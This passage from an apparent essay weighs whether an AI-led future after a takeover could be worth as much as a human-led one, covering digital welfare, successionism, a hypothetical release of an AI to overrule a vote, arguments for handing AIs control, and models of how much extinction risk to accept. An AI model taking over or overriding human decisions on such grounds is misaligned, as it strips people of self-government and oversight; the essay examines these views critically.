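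The octopus is some evidence that consciousness isn't a fluke. But octopuses and humans both became conscious through nervous systems shaped by natural selection, and an AI system might become just as capable by another route. One of Barnett's readers attributes much of the doubt to a view, influential in AI safety, that intelligence is a process for achieving goals, while joy, curiosity and friendship are among the things humans happen to want. On this view, an AI system could be intelligent without having joy, curiosity or friendship. Both Barnett and the reader reject this view, but nobody has refuted it.

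Suppose the AI systems have an even chance of being conscious, and their civilisation would be as good as ours if they were. The expected value of r is then 0.5. Digital people in a human-led future might also not be conscious, but the human leaders would know from their own case that consciousness exists and matters, and could wait for better evidence before filling galaxies with digital minds.

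Barnett also has some sympathy for the view that satisfied preferences matter morally whether or not anyone feels anything. On that view, doubts about consciousness are much less important, but it becomes urgent to define "preference", since a thermostat acts in some ways as if it wanted the room to be warm.

### Whether unaligned goals would produce good lives

The standard example of an unaligned AI is a system that turns everything into paperclips. Barnett doesn't think a strange goal would rule out a good life. A person's desire for a luxury wristwatch seems no nobler to him than an AI system's desire for another paperclip, yet the person can still enjoy the watch. A civilisation of paperclip makers might likewise take real pleasure in its work.

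In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He noted that many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. He thought corporations were an equally good comparison, and it is hard to feel parental pride in an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising profit.

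Christiano also distinguished an AI system's capacity to suffer from the value of its goals. If a system can suffer, it would be wrong to torture it, but that doesn't mean its goals are worth achieving on a cosmic scale. Similarly, we can object to torturing a bank robber without wanting the robbery to succeed.

Christiano thought the question mattered in practice because, if some kind of unaligned AI were a good successor and easy to build, people might do better to build it than to rely on an alignment method that could fail. He considered evolving a civilisation inside a simulation and handing control to it if it seemed likely to be similarly generous. One commenter objected that anyone willing to trust such a civilisation must already expect it to share roughly our values, which would make it more or less aligned.

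Barnett's best reply to the paperclip example is that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. He therefore expects unaligned systems to absorb human ideas about what is worth having, even if their goals aren't exactly what their developers intended. This description fits today's language models much better than the paperclip maximiser does. But he accepts that a system can understand human values without holding them, just as a historian can understand the Aztecs' reasons for human sacrifice without wanting to revive it.

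Lives spent serving a goal can also be bad. Humans have made chickens miserable as a side effect of producing cheap meat. One of Barnett's critics suggests that even very intelligent minds might find fear and stress useful, so an AI civilisation could contain a great deal of both. If r were negative, a takeover would be worse than extinction by asteroid.

A human-led future has a similar problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. If humans stayed in charge by keeping trillions of digital workers in conditions they hate, the future we are using as our standard would be worth much less than a flourishing one, and a takeover would look better by comparison. If the total welfare of that human-led future were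 negative, r would no longer make sense as a ratio.

### Who would create good lives on purpose

Barnett compares human and AI civilisations mostly by what they would consume. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misses where the value would come from, because computers built solely to run wonderful lives could hold far more welfare than computers built to do a job. The value of the future would then depend mostly on whether those in charge wanted to build computers for running such lives.

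Suppose, with invented numbers, that devoting all resources to ordinary purposes would produce one unit of welfare, while devoting them all to deliberately creating good lives would produce a thousand. A human civilisation that devotes 1 per cent of its resources to creating good lives gets 10 units from that 1 per cent and 0.99 from everything else. If AI systems devote nothing to creating good lives, r is about 0.09. If they devote 0.1 per cent, it is about 0.18, and if they devote 5 per cent, it is about 4.6. Most of the value comes from the few who are altruistic, so it hardly matters whether most of the population is selfish.

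Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on values closer to his own than those of AI systems would be. Barnett doubts that humans are especially promising, because very few are total utilitarians, many want to preserve wild nature even if wild animals suffer, and most of the sentient creatures they deliberately bring into existence are raised for food. He also points out that someone's happiness counts just as much if they created it for themselves. A huge population of modestly happy AI systems might have more total welfare than ten billion very rich humans.

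Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would give Shah's values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI with random values would give them an expected weight of one in a million. Shah would therefore expect a thousand times as much of what he cares about from the aligned AI. A utilitarian can replace Shah's values with utilitarianism and get the same result.

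Barnett asked whether Shah worries as much about the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago, so humans can't simply be born with it. Shah replied that he would think it very bad if future people came to believe that glory lies in war and enslaving enemies. But he shares much more background with future people than with an AI system, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

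The model treats an AI system's values as randomly drawn, which is unfair to systems trained on human writing. However, AI systems that took over would have taken control of the world from people who didn't want to give it up. That is evidence that they lack at least some respect for the wishes of others, so they are less likely than a typical system with the same training to use their power generously. Humans who seize power are unrepresentative of humanity for the same reason.

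Another reply is that human control keeps more options open. If AI systems turned out to be better at using the universe, humans could still hand it over later, whereas AI systems that had taken over might never hand it back. Barnett objects that this assumes humans would reflect and then choose well, and that every generation hands the world to its successors anyway. He is right that human control doesn't guarantee a good choice, but a total utilitarian should still value the chance to learn more before an irreversible step, because waiting even a century loses only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

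### Whether only speciesism remains

Someone who rejects all these replies might think r is about 1 and still want the future to belong to humans. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and considers it a form of speciesism. To show how little most people care about the species as such, he imagines two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and friendly or at least sentient aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone alive suffers through two hellish years and dies painfully, and new humans replace them. He suspects most people would prefer the first future, even though humanity ends in it.

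He is probably right about the preference, but the example shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about preserving the species. They might still care whether their heirs were human or alien if their own lives went equally well either way.

Other reasons for wanting human successors have little to do with biology. Frick values humanity somewhat as he would a culture or a work of art, and Scheffler thinks our projects need people to continue them. One of Barnett's critics says that each generation owes something to those it inherited from and to those who come next, and has no right to trade away its grandchildren's influence. These reasons aren't impartial, but people can hold them without thinking that a human's pain is worse than an AI system's equal pain, so "speciesist" seems the wrong word for those people.

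### Super-beneficiaries

A small chance of an extreme outcome could account for most of the expected value of r, the ratio of the value of an AI-led future to that of a human-led one. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to an AI-led future with no welfare, 40 per cent to one half as good as a human-led future, 9 per cent to one equally good, and 1 per cent to one a hundred times as good. Expected r is then 0 + 0.2 + 0.09 + 1, or 1.29. Nearly four fifths of that comes from the outcome with a 1 per cent chance. If that outcome also had no welfare, expected r would fall to 0.29.

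*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how a future could be much better than ours. It starts from Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose. Nozick thought such a being was an embarrassment for utilitarians, whose theory implies that we should all sacrifice ourselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom find the name offensive and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare.

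They describe nine ways in which a digital mind could become one. The simplest is that it might need much less energy than a human. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would yield 120 months of life instead of one. If each of those months were also ten times as happy, the same energy would produce 1,200 times as much welfare. Digital minds could also copy themselves in moments, so there might soon be vast numbers of them.

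The case for greater happiness comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all the offspring it would ever have had, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and they could leave out boredom as well. On theories that identify welfare with satisfied preferences, they could do even better by creating a mind that wants nothing except for at least fourteen stars to exist. (Many philosophers would take this as a reason to doubt those theories.)

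Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than human brains, but this adds less to total welfare than it seems to, because faster minds need more hardware. Speed matters more on person-affecting views, because a digital person who already exists could gain thousands of years of life in a single calendar year, without anyone new being created.

Ordinary political principles would cause trouble once super-beneficiaries existed. If a state paid an equal basic income to every person, human or digital, the payment would fall as digital people multiplied, until humans could no longer live on it. With one vote each, digital people would soon control taxation and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying might be fair, because we would surely limit human reproduction too if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

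Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries' share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% |
| B | 100% | none |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways of dividing resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do (B), or 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans (C). On the total view, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. The paper suggests that C might also be at least 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world so rich. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent would still be a hundred times everything humans produce now. The paper therefore favours making C more likely and A and B less likely, partly to hedge against moral error and partly to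 avoid conflict.

Policy C is a sensible compromise for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. A strict total utilitarian would consider it a large loss, since 0.01 per cent of 10¹⁶ lives is a trillion lives. Making the arrangement last is a harder problem, as Shulman and Bostrom recognise. They consider designing digital minds that want to uphold it, but worry about whether it is right to engineer someone's consent. Policy C also doesn't require a takeover, because humans could create super-beneficiaries themselves. An AI-led future could be hundreds of times better than a human-led one only if the humans insisted on something like policy A.

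### A theory that keeps some humans

A total utilitarian who prefers C to B needs a reason from outside the theory. In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Frank Hong looks for a reason that refers only to welfare. He starts with a principle he calls "beneficent replacement", under which replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's welfare, always makes the world better. Under this principle, repeating the replacement until no humans remain gives the best world.

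Most familiar theories accept the principle, since each replacement raises both total and average welfare. Prioritarians must accept it too, because even after they discount the extra happiness, ten very happy lives outweigh one happy life. Strict person-affecting views reject it, since nobody is better off for having been replaced, but they imply only that the new world is no better, not that it is worse.

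Hong gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He compares this to preferring to save the last hundred polar bears over building a shopping mall that would bring more total welfare to a thousand humans. If W is a group's total welfare and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, the value of a world is

g(W of super-beneficiaries) + g(W of humans).

Suppose that g is the square root and that super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If humans receive x per cent of the resources, the value is √(1000 × (100 − x)) + √x, which is highest when x is about 0.1. If the ratio is ten thousand instead of a thousand, the value is highest when humans receive about 0.01 per cent, the same share as in policy C.

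If g is the square root, the theory ranks full replacement of humans only slightly below the best possible division, with scores of 316.2 and 316.4. If g is the natural logarithm, the best division is half each, and leaving humans with nothing is infinitely bad. Hong gives no independent reason to choose one function over the other, so the theory can make human extinction almost trivial or infinitely bad, depending on which one is used.

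The view also depends on how we sort individuals into groups. If everyone is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, full replacement again ranks highest. Splitting a group in two can also raise the score even when nobody benefits. Hong blocks this by saying that worlds with different groups are incomparable. But a world with no humans seems to have one group fewer than a world with some, so to compare the two he must still count humans as a group after they have all died.

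Hong admits that the theory has another unwelcome result. Suppose a few royals are extremely happy, while an enormous number of other people have lives barely worth living. If the masses have more total welfare, the theory can imply that creating one more royal with a mediocre life is better than doubling the welfare of everyone else. He accepts results like this for the sake of human survival, though giving up the claim that only welfare matters could achieve the same end more simply.

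### Hendrycks's charge

Hendrycks thinks policy C, under which AI systems get the cosmos and humans get a terrarium, shows utilitarians' priorities. In the September 2026 essay, he calls the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies a "severe insider threat" and says the government should eventually block it. He would prefer AI systems to follow common-sense morality or Eigenism, his theory of connectedness.

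In an AI Frontiers essay, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. It does quote some prominent people, including the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Rich Sutton, who has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it.

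Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would risk. Suppose voters decide to keep humans in charge of everything, and this limits the future to a hundredth of the welfare it could have had. A strict total utilitarian would prefer even a 90 per cent risk of extinction if it came with a 10 per cent chance of achieving all of that possible welfare. Such a person might be tempted to release an AI system that could overrule the vote.

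The inference is valid for someone who accepts the total view, thinks it right to do whatever has the best expected result, and is confident about the numbers. Few people meet all three conditions. Many who rank outcomes by total welfare also accept limits on what anyone may do to bring them about, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise because they doubt that any one theory is completely right. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence consists of friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect people in AI companies to effective altruism, which is weak evidence of how those people would act in such a case.

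Effective altruists have also replied that they are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. One argues that even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy AI systems would need to solve alignment first, because a misaligned system wouldn't aim at anyone's welfare. This is a good objection to rushing, but it is less helpful against Hendrycks's more worrying example, a deliberate handover to AI systems that utilitarians trust. Adelstein has argued that philosophically reflective AIs should be given control because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly.

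The Effective Altruism Survey asked people in the movement whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings.

| Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.2% | about 47% |
| Those who made AI risk a top priority | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| The most highly engaged | 32.7% | 33.6% |

So a minority of the movement as a whole holds this belief, but it is more common among the people most likely to work on AI. The survey didn't ask whether AI should replace humanity, and someone could agree with the statement but still want humans to stay in charge so that digital minds have good lives. The respondents weren't a sample of AI company employees, so we can't use the figures to confirm or refute Critch's estimates.

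### Successors, heirs and rulers

Journalists now often call the view that AI should replace humanity "successionism". Some supporters expect AI systems to be happier or morally better than we are, while others want more intelligence in the universe or see replacement as the next step in evolution. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry hold this last view (openparliament.ca).

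Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term obscures the many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by separate AI systems but hope to become "posthuman" themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds to computers. Some say ordinary humans could live alongside these posthumans. Torres finds that implausible, because the posthumans would regard us as useless and want our resources, and therefore thinks this outlook would also lead to human extinction.

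The distinction is useful because a person can object to an AI takeover and still favour a future without biological humans. But Torres is too quick to infer what people want from what might happen. Someone who hopes that humans and posthumans will coexist may be naive, but does not favour extinction. Torres's prediction also assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them, although even humans spend money to protect white rhinos.

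In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that few people in San Francisco seem to welcome extinction, but that many accept what she calls "handoverism". On this view, humanity survives in comfort and entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. Some consider this the best available outcome, while others merely think it better than death. Teslo asks how most of humanity would give its consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards.

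This became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources. He had also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently spoken against giving up human control, without naming Anthropic.

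Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), reported that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

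Amodei drew a comparison with autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Someone who counts only welfare can't quite agree, because they value self-government only for its tendency to make lives go better. If an AI system reliably made lives go better still, they would no longer have that reason to keep self-government. People who value self-government for its own sake can refuse a handover even if they believe r would be 2.

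His distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for a car, but less clear for an AI system that allocates hospital beds or one that sets interest rates, since both would be completing tasks. Voters could approve each such system separately and still find that they had very little left to decide.

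## AI risk arguments that count only people alive now

If nobody knows whether an AI-led future would be better or worse than a human-led one, an argument for preventing an AI takeover is more useful if it doesn't depend on the answer. The simplest such argument counts only people alive now, not future lives, animals or digital minds. A takeover that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so even a one-in-a-thousand risk of that means 8 million expected deaths. Barnett's objection doesn't affect this argument, because happy AI systems in the distant future would not compensate the people they replaced.

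### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, though it reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone's life is worth.

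The United States has about 330 million people. Cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives on average, which at $10 million each is worth $3.3 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so they give each American a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. They value a life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, which makes a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. They expect a decade of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research to cost less than $400 billion. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost, even counting only the 80 per cent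 of it that goes to Americans alive today.

The weakest step is the estimate that the programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and they judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. The AI part is easier to justify, because it costs at most $10 billion and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000.

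That seems a low bar if the risk is anywhere near their starting point, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century. They add his estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, spread the total evenly over the century, and put an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1 per cent per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ord gave human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by 2120. That now looks much too slow, so this decade probably carries more of the AI risk than an even spread implies.

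The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a far larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He observes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Assuming a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI within ten years, he calculates that the optimal spending to reduce it is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, even if future generations count for nothing.

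This figure doesn't seem to follow from its inputs. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At his value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The model appears to compare ten years of safety spending with one year of lost consumption. Shulman and Thornley's programme, by contrast, costs about $1,200 per American and brings a benefit of about $5,500 at the same value of life, before discounting. The case for spending on behalf of people alive now therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and there is little evidence about that.

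### What longtermists would add

If there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, as estimated earlier, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves ten trillion of them on average, compared with 8 million lives among people alive today. A government that counted future lives in full would therefore pay about a million times as much for that cut as one that counted only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley say this might involve paying researchers large salaries to leave risky fields, cutting pensions and medical care, and building sealed colonies where people train to rebuild civilisation. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy, and that longtermists should not ask for it, even in private.

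Refuges are the clearest example of what ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. A refuge would save very few of the people alive at the time, but it might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

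They argue that longtermists lose little by accepting these limits, because the best safety measures pass the ordinary test anyway and further measures often reduce some of the same risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

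A longtermist could reply that a quarter of a point is still worth 25 trillion lives. The argument is more convincing as advice about what voters will accept than as proof that the difference is small.

If we count only people alive now, we also have no reason to worry about an AI system that obeys us while we mistreat anyone else. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, expects moral errors to reduce the value of the future more than extinction risk does. His examples include digital versions of factory farms and a failure to help wild animals. Shulman and Thornley's sum would leave out these harms.

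### Growth against survival

Unlike preventing a pandemic, delaying AI might deprive people of cures. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would immediately end all these deaths, a delay that reduced extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, but about 15 months of delay would lose as many. Under Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, the same reduction justified a delay of up to ten million years.

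In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and plays the same role as η in Ramsey's formula. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit, but if γ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling.

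When γ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is

u = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of about $250,000 and $40,000. The average American therefore has a welfare of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. Infinite wealth would be worth at most a one-in-seven risk of death, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth 6. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring some of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

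The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting in each case. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

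Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on welfare doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, so with a death rate of 1 per cent a person can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth about as much as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 25 per cent.

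In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. If γ is 1, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it is best not to start for either value of γ.

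Jones's formula includes people who are not yet born, but they affect only the discount rate. The figures in the table therefore also hold for people alive now who discount their own future at 1 per cent a year. Giving more weight to later generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates don't change, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if they halve. The last figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. If the number of births is fixed instead, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

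In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include that option. After a later correction to its code, a pause came out best in some cases.

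### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom takes up the same question for people alive today, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If the medicine would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

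These are limits for a choice between now and never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the best wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m + s) / (m − n)],

where p is the risk today, s is the rate at which it falls, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. (If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.) *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

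| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk. But in the model, 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes during that year, so waiting longer would do slightly more harm than good.

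That annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly, so that people have 40 years left on average. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.8 per cent, because most people alive today are far from old age. Putting the actual rate into the formula lowers the risk at which one should launch from about 19 to about 6 per cent. The death rate would be somewhat higher after a long wait, since today's population would have aged, but the correction would still make several of the short waits in the table much longer.

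In more detailed versions of the model, people discount the future, value extra years less when they already expect many, or learn about the risk from safety tests. Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. People who are old or ill should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

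In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In the comments on the paper, he adds that he wouldn't endorse its person-affecting perspective all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

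Several commenters object that the model is too narrow even if only people alive now count, because those people may want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This is a fair reply about families, but it doesn't address people who want humanity to continue. Others point out that a badly aligned AI, or a well-aligned one serving a few powerful people, could do worse things than kill us. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps by a lot. Waiting would also do less harm if medical research slowed ageing without superintelligence, as Bostrom agrees.

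Selfishness can make people less cautious than concern for humanity would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. He worries that better safety techniques might therefore encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

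### Four views of the same choices

Shulman and Thornley favor spending on safety research that does not delay AI, as would someone hoping for a longer life. Views differ much more about delaying AI, and about an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

| View | Delaying AI to make it safer | Takeover that kills everyone | Takeover that spares people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worth a very long wait if an AI-led future would be much worse than a human-led one | Depends almost entirely on the welfare in the AI-led future | Much the same, since 8 billion people are a tiny part of the total |
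| Person-affecting view, counting people alive now | Worth a wait only while it saves more of them than it costs | A disaster for 8 billion people | Could be better than no AI if people are healthy and well treated |
| Valuing the human species | Worth a long wait, if nothing else ends humanity first | The worst outcome | Less bad, but humanity might lose much of what made it valuable |
| Everyday partiality | Depends on whether one's family needs cures soon or can wait | A disaster for everyone one loves | Depends on how one's family would live and what say they would have |

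The two takeovers differ greatly in the person-affecting row. Bostrom observes that, on his assumptions, even a superintelligence certain to be misaligned might be acceptable, because it is far from certain to kill everyone. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who values self-government. A person-affecting view can avoid it by counting the loss of freedom as a harm to the people who lose it, but Bostrom's models measure only the length and quality of life.

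### What the public is worried about

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. This figure is compatible with every row of the table. Someone might support the ban because they fear for their own life, for their children or for humanity, or because they doubt that an AI-led future would be worth having.

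The majority support for a ban on sentient AI is slightly more informative. Few supporters can both hold the total view and expect digital minds to be happy, because the ban would then give up most of the welfare the future could contain.

Surveys suggest that people have mixed reasons for wanting to prevent extinction. Americans rank preventing it below healthcare and poverty, which fits a concern for people alive now, yet two of their main reasons for calling it bad are lost progress and a duty to future generations. Behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter cites falling birth rates as evidence that most people care little about posterity, and another answers that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. But people can have few children for reasons unrelated to posterity, and storing waste safely is a small sacrifice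 compared with giving up a cure for cancer.

No recent poll seems to have asked Americans to choose between the reasons in the table. A more revealing question would describe a ten-year delay that makes extinction less likely but makes cures arrive too late for some people who are now ill. Someone who supports a ban when nobody mentions cures might answer differently if their mother could die because of the delay.
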